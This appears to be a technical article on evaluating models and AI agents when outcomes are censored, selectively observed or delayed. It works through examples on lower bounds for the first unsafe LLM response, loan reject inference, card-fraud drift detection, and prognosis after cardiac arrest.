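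The researchers want a lower bound for each prompt, such that for 90% of prompts the first unsafe response comes no earlier than the bound. For the prompt above, the average wait is 1,000 responses, but there is a 10% chance that an unsafe one comes within the first 105. A model predicts the bound from the text of the prompt, and the researchers adjust its predictions as for a conformal lower bound on a patient's survival. Here, though, the testers decide when to stop sampling, so they know the censoring weights exactly.

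Davidov and colleagues also choose the testing probabilities that make the average weight as small as possible with a limited number of responses. Suppose half the prompts need 100 responses for a full test, half need 900, and the tester can generate an average of 100 per prompt. If she divides the responses equally between the two groups, she tests all of the first group and a random ninth of the second. Each test in the second group then has a weight of nine, which makes the estimate unsteady. Davidov and colleagues' method would test half of the first group and a sixth of the second. This uses the same number of responses but lowers the average weight from 5 to 4 and the largest from 9 to 6.

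They tested this on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, completed the first half of each sentence, and an automatic classifier labeled the result as toxic or not. With the optimized budget, the bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget tested. The model's unadjusted predictions were too cautious, and a simpler way of assigning the budget gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small.

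As with the patients' bounds, the 90% is an average and may not hold among the prompts with the highest bounds. The method also assumes that new prompts resemble the tested ones, which fails if users start looking for prompts that break the model. Finally, the bounds depend on the classifier's accuracy, because wrongly passing a response as safe makes the wait seem longer than it is.

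## Loans: outcomes seen only for accepted applicants

A lender never sees whether the applicants it turns down would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. It may also wait a year or more to see whether the others repay. The selective labels problem also affects firms that want to hand a human task to an AI agent. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data then come from the same decision process that the new system is meant to improve.

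### Calibrated for accepted applicants only

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 applicants a probability of repaying, and a loan officer interviews them before she decides. The numbers are invented, and in a real lender's records the last column would be blank:

| Stated probability | Applicants | Accepted | Accepted who repay | Rejected who would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 360 | 342 (95%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
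| 80% | 300 | 150 | 120 (80%) | 75 of 150 (50%) |
| 60% | 300 | 0 | no loans | 90 of 300 (30%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated on the 510 loans that the lender made. Over all 1,000 applicants, it predicts 800 repayments, but only 655 people would repay. Nobody in the 60% row has ever received a loan, so the model had no outcomes to learn from there. In the other two rows, the officer turned down weaker applicants based on interview information that the model doesn't have.

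Once an agent replaces the officer, the missing interviews cost the lender money. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) bases its profit calculations on an average loan of 375 dollars at 17.33% interest. If the lender loses half of what a defaulting borrower owes, a repaid loan earns 65 dollars and a default costs 155, so lending is profitable when the chance of repayment is above 70.5%. The agent would therefore accept all 300 applicants in the 80% row, predicting an average profit of 21 dollars per loan. Only 65% of them would repay, and the lender would lose an average of 12 dollars per loan.

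Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, prove that calibration survives selection if, among cases with the same score, those selected turn out right as often as the rest. A cut-off on the score meets this condition, but selection by a loan officer with extra information usually doesn't. In Microsoft's search advertising, raters judge whether an ad is relevant even if no user sees it, so the researchers could measure calibration before and after a filter. The same model's calibration error was under 2 points for all candidate ads and about 8 points for those that passed. Refitting the scores on the ads that passed removed 60% to 71% of the error. A lender needs the opposite correction, from the selected applicants to all of them, but has no outcomes for rejected applicants to fit it on.

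### Worst-case bounds

Let m be the share of outcomes that are missing, s the success rate among the observed cases, and u the unknown rate among the missing ones. The overall success rate is

(1 − m) × s + m × u.

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between (1 − m)s and (1 − m)s + m, an interval of width m. In the example, 49% of the outcomes are missing, and the overall repayment rate is between 46.2% and 95.2%. Having ten times as many applicants would not narrow this interval if the officer kept rejecting the same share.

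Intervals from real data can be wider still. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses the 2012 records of the US online lender LendingClub, which made 53,367 loans from 390,644 applications. Of the borrowers, 8,644 (16%) defaulted. If every applicant had received a loan, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%.

Worst-case bounds can still settle some decisions if the analyst calculates them separately for each confidence level. In the 95% row of the example, only a tenth of the outcomes are missing, so the repayment rate is between 85.5% and 95.5%. Even the lower bound is above the break-even rate of 70.5%, so the agent can accept everyone in the row. In the 80% row, the repayment rate is between 40% and 90%, so it could be above or below break-even.

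The same reasoning can show that one decision rule is better than another. Suppose an old rule makes 60 mistakes on the 510 known outcomes, a new rule makes 30, and the two disagree on 20 of the 490 missing cases. In the worst case for the new rule, the old rule is right about every missing case. The new rule then makes 50 mistakes and the old one 60, so the new rule is more accurate however the missing cases would have turned out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends this check to two groups of people and a fairness requirement. If the old rule fails the check, the paper's method can construct a single alternative that is at least as fair and makes fewer mistakes in both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are.

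### Narrowing the interval

It may be reasonable to assume that rejected applicants repay no more often than accepted ones with the same score. In the 80% row, this assumption lowers the top of the interval from 90% to 80%.

Mansouri instead limits the factor by which the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and missing cases with the same recorded features. A limit of 1 means the outcomes are missing at random. Accepted applicants in the 80% row repay with odds of 4 to 1. With a limit of 2, between 67% and 89% of the rejected applicants would repay, and the rate for the whole row would be between 73% and 84%. That whole interval is above the break-even rate, so the lender would accept everyone in the row. It would lose money, because the true odds for the rejected applicants are 1 to 1. With a limit of 4, the interval for the row is 65% to 87%, which contains the true rate but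 extends below break-even, so it doesn't settle the decision. The lender can't tell from the records which limit is right.

Mansouri tested the effect of a wrong limit by taking loans with known outcomes and hiding about 55% of the outcomes in a way that required a limit of 3. He then estimated, for several models, the average loss on the worst 5% or 10% of forecasts. With any tested limit below 2, the unwidened intervals never contained the true value. When he assumed that the outcomes were missing at random, all 120 comparisons between two models produced a winner, but 16 of the winners were wrong. With a limit of 3, 37 of the 60 comparisons for the worst 5% produced the correct winner, and the other 23 were undecided.

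### Weighting and expert agreement

Censoring weights let accepted applicants represent similar rejected ones. In the first two rows of the example, weighting by the chance of acceptance gives a repayment rate of 89%, while the true rate is 81%, because the weights can't account for what the officer heard. The 60% row has no accepted applicants to weight. Such gaps are common. In LendingClub's records, 180,903 applicants, or 46%, had a credit score below 660, and none of them got a loan.

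De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such gaps are typical when people make the decisions, because the clearest cases all go the same way. They propose treating rejection as the outcome for any kind of case that experts almost always reject. They tried this on calls to a child-protection hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. It made little difference to measured accuracy, probably because staff were rarely that consistent in dismissing calls. The method assumes that consistent experts are right. A calibration check on these labels measures agreement with the experts, so it would miss any mistake they all make.

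### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long estimated the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, a practice called reject inference. Most studies have tested it only on accepted applicants, which leaves the estimates for rejected applicants unchecked. Kozodoi and colleagues had a better test, using data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019 and granted 1,967 of them without scoring the applicant. Of these borrowers, 66% defaulted (missed payments for at least three months in a row), compared with 39% of the 39,579 whom Monedo had accepted after scoring.

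The dataset also contains 18,047 rejected applications. If these were all the rejections, worst-case bounds would put the default rate for all scored applicants between 27% and 58%. The random loans defaulted at a rate well above 58%, so the dataset probably contains only some of the rejections. This fits Monedo's historical acceptance rate, which Kozodoi and colleagues put at 20% to 40%.

They trained a model with each method and tested it on the random loans. The last column is the default rate among the applicants whom the model rates safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%:

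| Treatment of rejected applicants | Brier score | Defaults among the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.182 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as defaults | 0.235 | 31.4% |
| Label them by a cut-off on the model's score | 0.183 | 24.6% |
| Model acceptance and repayment together (Heckman) | 0.183 | 23.8% |
| Reweight the accepted applicants | 0.184 | 23.5% |
| Assign defaults at random, by score band (parceling) | 0.180 | 24.0% |
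| Label a selected few | 0.176 | 22.1% |

Most of the methods barely improve on leaving the rejected applicants out. Counting all rejected applicants as defaults is worse than a constant forecast of 66%, which would score 0.224. The last method, by Kozodoi and colleagues, first discards the rejected applicants who are most and least like the accepted ones, then labels only those a simple model is confident about. In their simulations, the best versions labeled fewer than a tenth of the rejected applicants, because labeling more of them introduced more errors.

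Heckman's method allows for information that influenced the decision but is missing from the record, such as the interview. In the simulations, it beat the selective method only when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the model's decisions. One way to make such corrections work is to find a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on acceptance. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reexamines a published study of a German bank with 4,000 accepted applicants, 169 of whom defaulted. It finds no such characteristic there or in a second, much larger dataset. Banks look for facts that predict repayment and base their decisions on them, so a useful predictor has nearly always affected who got a loan.

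Guessed outcomes were more useful for estimating how well a finished model would perform. Kozodoi and colleagues drew random outcomes for the rejected applicants, using probabilities from an earlier scoring model, and averaged the results over many draws. Their estimates of the Brier score were typically off by 0.007, compared with 0.031 when they used accepted applicants alone and 0.035 with weighting. The method depends on the earlier model's probabilities being roughly right, which a lender couldn't have confirmed without granting some loans at random.

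### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Sometimes one decision-maker rejects an applicant whom another would have accepted. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used such differences between judges to evaluate models for bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant commits another crime only if a judge releases him. Their method, called contraction, relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*).

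Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient one releases 90, of whom 18 reoffend, and the strict one releases 70, of whom 12 reoffend. To compare a model with the strict judge, the analyst starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and has the model pick the 20 riskiest to detain. If 10 of those 20 reoffended, the remaining 70 include 8 reoffenders, fewer than the strict judge's 12. This comparison uses only observed outcomes, but it can't test a model that releases more people than the lenient judge, or one that would have released some of the 10 he detained.

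Randomly assigning applicants to loan officers also narrows the worst-case bounds. Suppose a lenient officer accepts 90 of 100 applicants and 63 repay, so the repayment rate for all applicants is between 63% and 73%. A second officer accepts 70 of 100 and 66 repay, which gives a range of 66% to 96%. If chance differences between the two groups are negligible, the same rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 66% and 73%.

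Economists also use the assignment as an instrument, meaning something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. If a strict officer accepts 50 applicants and 45 repay, the lenient officer makes 40 more loans and gets 18 more repayments, a rate of 45%. Chen, Li and Mao prove that this ratio equals the repayment rate of all applicants only under a further condition, for example that the officers' difference in leniency is unrelated to the applicants' chance of repaying. Officers disagree mostly about doubtful applicants, so the condition usually fails. It must have failed here, because 45% is below the 63% minimum set by the lenient officer's own loans. Chen, Li and Mao call the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong and derive bounds that apply when those assumptions fail.

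The 45% is still useful because, if the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, it is the repayment rate of the 40 applicants they disagree about. That rate is far below the break-even rate of 70.5%, so the lender should reject these applicants, as the strict officer does. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018) use similar borderline applicants to test a British lender for bias, since unbiased staff should earn equal profits on them in every group. A firm whose reviewers differ in strictness can make such comparisons for an agent's cases if it assigns the cases at random and records who reviewed each one.

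### Accepting some applicants at random

The lender can avoid all of these assumptions by accepting some rejected applicants at random. Suppose 3,000 applicants fall in the 80% row and the officer rejects half. The lender gives loans to a random tenth of the 1,500 rejected applicants, and 75 of those 150 repay. It can estimate the repayment rate for the whole row at 65%, with a standard error of about 2 points, which is clearly below break-even. The 150 loans lose 6,750 dollars, whereas letting an agent accept all 3,000 applicants would have lost 36,000 dollars. However, the lender can't make this estimate until the loans come due.

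If Monedo's 1,967 random loans were of the average size that Kozodoi and colleagues assume, they would have lost about 80 dollars each, or 158,000 dollars in total. This estimate is probably too high, because on the same assumptions Monedo's ordinary loans would have lost money too. In their calculations, using a better estimate of default rates to choose how many applicants to accept raised profit by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, or 21 dollars a loan. If the random loans brought the same benefit, they would pay for themselves after about 7,400 loans.

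Other lenders have kept the cost down by making the loans small or by limiting which applicants can get one at random. In *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), a Nigerian lender automatically approved 4% of its new applicants whatever their credit score, with first loans of at most about 36 dollars. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a lender near Manila that randomized only among borderline applicants. In the example, a random loan loses 45 dollars in the 80% row and 89 in the 60% row, so lending only near the threshold halves the cost of each outcome, but the lender learns nothing about the 60% row. Keeping the random share small can also limit the total cost. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, choosing 8% of actions at random lowered the expected score by about 0.5%.

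### How a threshold limits what an agent can learn

An agent that refuses every applicant below its autonomy threshold sees outcomes only for those above it, and its operator then uses those outcomes to update the agent and the threshold. Suppose 92% of a group of applicants would repay and the threshold is 90%. There is a 21% chance that three or more of the first 20 borrowers default, which puts the measured repayment rate at 85% or lower. If the agent then stops lending to the group, no later outcome can correct the estimate. If a group with a true rate of 85% repays unusually well at first, the agent keeps lending to it until enough defaults correct the estimate. The lasting errors are therefore mostly needless refusals. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) finds that thresholds can settle too high in this way, and that minority applicants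 with historically lower credit scores then get too few loans.

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out when a lender should stop lending to a group of applicants it cannot tell apart. If later profits count for less than earlier ones, the best policy starts lenient, becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate, and may stop lending for good. If the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, the chance of acceptance should never fall to zero. An agent due to be replaced in six months is closer to the first case, and a lending process that will run for decades is closer to the second.

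Many agents have the opposite gap, because reviewers check the invoices below the threshold and nobody checks the payments that the agent makes alone. Those outcomes exist, so a random audit takes only the reviewers' time and puts nobody at risk. If the operator can make only a few checks, she can choose the cases whose outcomes would narrow the bounds most. Mansouri revealed about 16% of the hidden loan outcomes this way and removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when he picked them at random. The chosen cases are not representative, so she can use them to tighten the bounds but can't treat their success rate as the agent's.

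Randomly approving an applicant below the threshold means taking an action that the agent would reject based on its own forecast. This is defensible if the loss is small, the firm bears most of it, and the result will guide many later decisions. Even lenders have to consider harm to others, because defaulting on a small loan may still damage the borrower's credit record. If an agent declines to renew a prescription because two drugs may interact dangerously, nobody should renew it at random to learn the outcome.

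An operator can sometimes learn how a rejected action would have turned out without taking the risk. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency trading system that keeps checking the market after it declines a trade. A coding agent's operator can run a rejected change in a test environment, although that won't reveal problems that appear only in real use. If no such check is possible and nobody more lenient handles similar cases, the success rate of actions below the threshold could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the operator has no evidence for lowering the threshold.

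## Card fraud: detecting drift while outcomes are pending

Unlike a refused loan, an approved card payment usually gets an outcome, but it can take weeks or months to arrive. Meanwhile, fraudsters keep changing their methods, so the bank's fraud model can get much worse before any outcome shows it.

### How fraud comes to light

A fraud model scores each payment and sends the riskiest ones to investigators as alerts. Investigators have time to check only a few alerts, and labels for the vast majority of payments arrive days later, after customers have had time to report unauthorized charges (Dal Pozzolo, 2015). An online shop often learns of fraud through a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank returns the money. Chargebacks take time because cardholders must first notice and dispute the misuse (*Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information*, 2018). Some cardholders rarely check their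 statements, according to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), so undisputed payments include frauds that nobody has spotted. *Real-time dynamic graph learning with temporal attention for financial fraud detection* reports that confirmation often takes up to a month at the Chinese payment company Ant Financial.

*Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) lists the steps that produce a fraud label: the bank must authorize the payment, someone must report the fraud, and the report must mature. Even then, the label may be wrong, marking a genuine payment as fraud or the reverse. Declined payments, like refused loans, have no outcome.

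Quick labels from investigators are enough to measure a fraud model's precision, the share of its alerts that are right, but measuring its recall, the share of all frauds that it flags, also requires slower labels from customers. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments, 109 of them fraudulent, and its model flags 100 payments, 70 of which are frauds. Investigators soon establish that precision is 70%. The other 39 frauds are among the 9,900 approved payments, and the bank usually learns of them only when customers report them. Until then, it can't calculate that recall is 70/109, or 64%. If fraudsters find a way past the model, precision can stay at 70% while recall falls sharply.

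### Detectors that watch the error rate

Standard drift detectors monitor the error rate for a rise as labels come in. DDM, the Drift Detection Method, tracks the error rate p over all labels so far and its standard error s. It stores their values from the point where p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It warns when p + s exceeds p_min + 2s_min and declares drift when p + s exceeds p_min + 3s_min.

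If an agent's error rate is 5% after 2,000 labels, the standard error is 0.49 percentage points, and DDM declares drift when the measured error rate plus its standard error reaches 6.5%. If the true error rate then doubles to 10%, detecting the change takes about 500 more labels, because DDM averages over all labels, including those from before the change. At 100 labels a day, the alarm would come five days after the change if labels were immediate, and 35 days after if each label took 30 days to arrive.

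ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids the long average by keeping a window of recent outcomes and comparing its older and newer parts at many cut points. When two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part and reports a change. It reacts faster once the new labels arrive, but it has to wait just as long for them.

Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022) measured the effect of delay on ADWIN in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*. They used an artificial stream of 4,000 cases with a change halfway through, and a model that kept retraining on whatever labels it had. ADWIN detected the change well only when the model got labels for more than a quarter of the cases and the typical delay was under 200 cases. Otherwise it missed the change or reported it after the model had recovered. A detector that compares input features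 and needs no labels found the changes promptly, but Castellani and colleagues had created these changes by corrupting the most informative features, so they were bound to show up in that comparison.

### Why some changes stay hidden until new labels arrive

Suppose that on 1 March fraudsters learn to imitate trusted customers so well that the bank's payment records look exactly as they did before, although more of the payments are fraudulent. The features have the same distribution as they would if nothing had changed, and so do the model's scores, which depend only on the features. The labels that arrive during March are also the same, because they belong to payments from February or earlier.

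If the first label for a March payment arrives on 31 March, everything the bank has recorded before then is equally probable in both worlds. Any detector that relies on those records must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both. If it has a 5% chance of a false alarm over those 30 days, it also has only a 5% chance of catching the change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) cites the general result that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled cases without assumptions about how the data have changed.

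The argument fails if the change shows up in the features, for example as a burst of payments to one merchant, or if the bank has a few outcomes for new payments. Investigating alerts provides some of these outcomes, but only for payments that the model already flags, and it doesn't flag frauds that imitate trusted customers.

A random audit can supply the missing outcomes. Suppose reviewers check 100 randomly chosen decisions each week, and the agent's error rate rises from 5% to 10%. If 10 or more errors trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm in a normal week is 3%, and the chance of catching the increase in its first week is 55%. If the alarm instead requires 17 or more errors in 200 checks over two weeks, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%, and the chance of catching the increase is about 79%. The same audit would be of little use to the bank, because only 0.4% of its approved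 payments are fraudulent and 100 random checks would find no fraud about two times out of three.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Confidence-based performance estimation, or CBPE, is a popular way to monitor a model without labels. It comes from NannyML, a maker of open-source monitoring software, and uses the model's probabilities in place of the missing outcomes. For the bank's 10,000 payments, the calculation is:

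| Stated chance of fraud | Payments | Decision | Expected frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9,500 | approve | 19 |
| 5% | 400 | approve | 20 |
| 70% | 100 | flag | 70 |

The estimated recall is 70 out of 109, or 64%, which is correct if the probabilities are calibrated. The next table shows what happens to the estimate after three different changes:

| Change | True recall | CBPE estimate |
|---|---|---|
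| None | 64% | 64% |
| 1,000 payments move from the 0.2% row to the 5% row (input drift) | 45% | 45% |
| Fraud doubles, but each fraud looks as before (base-rate shift) | 64% | 75% |
| The true fraud rate in the 0.2% row rises to 1% (concept drift) | 38% | 64% |

CBPE handles input drift correctly because the probability for each kind of payment is still right. After the base-rate shift, it shows an improvement that didn't happen, because it counts the extra alerts in the model's favor but undercounts the extra frauds among the approved payments. After the concept drift, the model misses 115 frauds instead of 39, but the estimate doesn't change.

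Using CBPE to check calibration is circular, because it assumes the agent's probabilities are already calibrated. If an agent makes 300 payments at 96% confidence, CBPE will estimate that 96% of them are right, however many actually are. Recalibrating the probabilities on older outcomes helps correct a long-standing bias, but the estimate then assumes that the calibration from two months ago still holds, which is what a drift monitor is supposed to test.

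A related method reweights old, labeled cases until their features match the new ones. It too assumes that a case with given features turns out as it used to. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how a technical fault can break that assumption. Their model predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. They estimated its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. When users really became less active, reweighting was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. They then simulated a failed database join that set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. Reweighting was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 for assuming no change, because many users with zero recorded activity were as active as ever.

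### Five months of altered transactions

Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on a public dataset of 590,540 online card transactions spanning 182 days. Of these transactions, 3.5% were fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and divided the rest into five monthly windows. Three monitors compared each window with the first month. The first tracked the distribution of the model's scores, the second tracked 52 features, and the third tracked the model's uncertainty.

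He then altered the five windows in three ways. For input drift, he added growing amounts of random noise to three features. For mixed drift, he added noise and also reversed the labels of 3% to 30% of transactions. In the third version, he left the features alone and relabeled more and more frauds as genuine. The monitors responded to the first two in all five windows and to the third in none. The model's true F1 score shows how little this had to do with harm:

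| Window | Unaltered | Noise in the features | Only labels altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Month 3 | 0.152 | 0.146 | 0.079 |
| Month 5 | 0.142 | 0.123 | 0.008 |
| Drift detected | – | every month | never |

The monitors responded to harmless noise in the first month and missed an almost total failure in the fifth. They were certain to miss it, because none of them uses labels and only the labels had changed. The experiment therefore illustrates the impossibility argument but doesn't test it. The third version also isn't pure concept drift, because the relabeling cut the fraud rate from 3.6% in the first month to 0.2% in the fifth.

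The perfect detection rate for the other two versions should be treated with more caution. Solozobov counts a drift as detected when his evidence score falls more than 0.05 below the score for the unaltered version of the same month. A bank has only one version of each month, so it could not make that comparison. He also devised the score and chose the weights it gives to the completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness of the available evidence. The score falls as labels age, even if nothing else changes.

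He also simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days, during which no new outcomes arrived. Without drift, the score fell from 0.51 on day 30 to 0.04 on day 180, and with concept drift it was already 0.24 on day 60. These figures come from formulas with an assumed rate of decay, so a bank can't use them to determine how long it can safely go without outcomes.

In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Mastercard researchers Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a blind period of one to six months before labels confirm a fraud. Their system, PRODEM, uses a second model, or meta-model, to detect when the fraud model is getting worse. According to Solozobov, PRODEM works month by month from signals that are visible without labels, and the data are proprietary. A meta-model can do better than a plain drift alarm if it learns which visible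 changes have tended to come before a real decline. But it can learn only from periods whose outcomes are already known, so it would also miss a new kind of fraud that leaves no familiar trace.

### Telling more fraud from a worse model

Even when every label has arrived, an error-rate detector can raise an alarm about a model that hasn't changed. For example, a model that flags 90% of frauds and approves 70% of genuine payments is wrong 20% of the time if half of the cases are frauds, but 28% of the time if only a tenth are. The overall error rate rises because the model's error rate is higher on genuine payments, which now make up more of the cases.

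Prati and de Faria avoid this by monitoring recall together with specificity, the share of genuine payments that the model approves. A base-rate shift changes neither, because recall depends only on how frauds look and specificity only on how genuine payments look. The detector updates its recall estimate with each confirmed fraud and its specificity estimate with each confirmed genuine payment. It divides each estimate's squared distance from its earlier level by the variance expected from chance, and raises an alarm if the sum of the two results is too large.

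Choosing the alarm level takes some care. The usual statistical threshold is meant for a single test, but the detector makes a new test with every case. Prati and de Faria found that, over a whole run with no drift, it raised at least one false alarm between 8% and 68% of the time. They therefore set the threshold by simulation so that only 5% of such runs would have any. The table compares their detector with DDM on simulated streams:

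| Detector | Runs with a false alarm, no change | Extra false alarms after a base-rate shift | Catches a 20-point drop in specificity | Catches a 20-point drop in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and specificity | 5% | −0.2 points | 86% | 53% |
| DDM on all errors | 7% | +4.5 points | 93% | 41% |
| DDM, each class separately | 21% | −3.3 points | 96% | 79% |

The 4.5 points are an average, and base-rate shifts raised DDM's false alarms by as much as 70 points when the model made more mistakes on one class than on the other. The method in the bottom row had an untuned threshold and raised false alarms in a fifth of all runs, although it appears best at catching real changes.

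Drops in recall are hard to detect because only frauds provide evidence about them. In the shorter streams, the new detector caught a 20-point drop 19% of the time when about 25 frauds followed the change, and 85% of the time when about 250 did. Real card fraud is much rarer than in these simulations. In a public dataset of 284,807 transactions, 0.17% are fraudulent. To estimate a recall of 64% with a standard error of 5 points, a bank needs about 92 confirmed frauds, or about 53,000 transactions at that rate.

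Frauds also come in bursts, which leaves long gaps. Prati and de Faria found no fraud in 38% of windows of 1,000 transactions, compared with the 18% expected if frauds arrived independently. In those windows, recall is zero divided by zero, and some standard software records this as 0%, which looks like a complete failure. Prati and de Faria recommend reporting no value until the window contains a confirmed fraud.

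Prati and de Faria also tested the detector on four real datasets, none of them about card payments. When they drew cases at random within each class, it again raised no extra false alarms after base-rate shifts. But when they kept the cases in their original order, it raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on records of electricity prices and flight delays. With thresholds set on the original order, the detector raised no false alarms but missed almost all the real changes. Real data drift all the time, so an operator would have to decide how much drift is normal before she could use such an alarm.

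### Counting pending payments

Prati and de Faria deal with late labels separately. They recalibrate the probabilities on the labels received so far, then count each pending case in fractions, as CBPE does, and replace the fractions with the real outcome when the label arrives. They show that any remaining error depends on how miscalibrated the probabilities are for the unlabeled cases. In one set of simulations without delay, each point of miscalibration shifted the estimated recall by about a third of a point.

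They tried this on the 284,807 card transactions, simulating a bank that learns the outcome of every payment it approves but of only a random tenth of those it flags. The table shows the average error in the estimated recall, in percentage points:

| Treatment of missing outcomes | No delay | Average delay of 300 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | −43 | −42 |
| Count them by recalibrated probability | −1 | −14 |
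| Count each audited payment ten times | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Recalibrated probabilities worked well when labels arrived on time, but not when they were late. The random audit worked in both cases because it didn't depend on the model. However, it became very noisy when Prati and de Faria gave more weight to recent cases, because that left the equivalent of fewer than two frauds in memory.

In another run, Prati and de Faria estimated a model's F1 from its own scores without recalibrating them, and got 0.95 when the true value was 0.01. The missing labels all belonged to payments the model had flagged, and its scores naturally matched those flags.

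The correction can also make the recall estimate worse. In a simulation, every case eventually got a label, but frauds took much longer to confirm than genuine payments. Leaving out the pending cases happened to give almost the right recall, while filling them in gave an estimate 5 to 6 points too high.

Prati and de Faria tested their drift detector with every label available immediately, and tested the correction for late labels without the detector, so their results don't show that the two work together. Fractions based on old outcomes make recent payments look like old ones, which could hide a new kind of fraud until its labels arrive. If the label delay is longer than the monitor's memory, the estimate is based only on the model's own predictions.

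### When the change is faster than the labels

Whether a delay of 60 days is long depends on how fast things change. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, express this as the delay-to-drift ratio, the delay divided by the time that the change takes, and test ratios of 0.25, 1 and 2. To see why it matters, take an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and whose error rate climbs steadily from 5% to 10% over 60 days:

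| Delay | Ratio | Extra errors before the first new label | Error rate in the newest labels on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 0.25 | 94 | 8.75% |
| 60 days | 1 | 1,500 | 5% |
| 120 days | 2 | 4,500 | 5% |

With a ratio of 0.25, the operator sees most of the decline while it is happening. With a ratio of 2, the first label from the decline arrives two months after the decline is complete, and the newest labels won't show the full 10% until day 180.

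Awad and Sengar also studied a partial remedy called re-evaluation. While a case waits for its label, the model keeps learning from other labels and can score that case again. Across 15 learning methods, re-evaluation recovered performance lost to the delay when the data were drifting, but made no difference when they were stable. A bank could use it to recheck payments that it might still reverse. However, the methods that offered the best value on artificial data were not the best on real data. Awad and Sengar couldn't calculate the ratio for the real datasets because nobody knew how long each change had taken. An operator has the same problem and can only compare the label delay with the speed of past changes.

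Since she can't slow the fraudsters down, she can try to shorten the delay with a proxy outcome, an early signal that stands in for the final one. *Mind the gap* describes how Meta did this for customers' failures to pay, which may take weeks or months to discover. Meta trained its models on signals from shortly after each transaction. These signals are less accurate than the final outcomes but reflect current behavior, and training on them raised revenue by a statistically significant amount in live use. The operator of an invoice agent could treat suppliers' queries in the first week as an early sign of wrong payments, as long as she keeps checking against the final outcomes that queries still predict errors as they used to.

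## Coma after cardiac arrest: outcomes that treatment decisions remove

When a comatose patient dies because doctors withdraw life support, waiting longer can't show whether the patient would have recovered. A bank, by contrast, usually learns eventually whether a payment it approved was fraudulent.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who were unresponsive when they reached a US hospital after a cardiac arrest. The outcome is known for 1,068 of them, the "certain" cases. Of these, 726 regained consciousness and left the hospital alive, and 342 stayed unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death. The other 1,429 are "uncertain" cases, of whom 867 died after doctors withdrew life support and 562 died after organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

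### Why the deaths are not evidence

When life support is withdrawn, the patient dies whether or not the forecast was right, so the hospital's records look the same in both cases. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, call a forecast transformative if acting on it kills someone who would have recovered, and operative if it changes only how a patient with no prospect of recovery dies.

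Some withdrawals probably come too early. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), which covers nearly the same patients, half of the withdrawals took place within 76 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered woke only after 91 hours.

The 562 other deaths are harder to classify. Some of these patients would have died whatever anyone did, but Elmer and colleagues treat their outcomes as uncertain because doctors may have held back treatments such as dialysis. Among the certain cases, 68% recovered. Counting the 562 deaths as observed failures would lower the rate to 45%.

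### How a biased forecast comes true

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 comatose patients into two groups, forecasting a 60% chance of recovery for one and 2% for the other. Doctors continue treatment for everyone in the 60% group. In the 2% group, they withdraw treatment unless the family objects, and a tenth of families object, regardless of the patient's condition.

| Stated chance of recovery | Patients | Would recover if treated | Treatment continued | Recorded recoveries |
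|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 360 (60%) | 600 | 360 (60%) |
| 2% | 400 | 80 (20%) | 40 | 8 (2%) |

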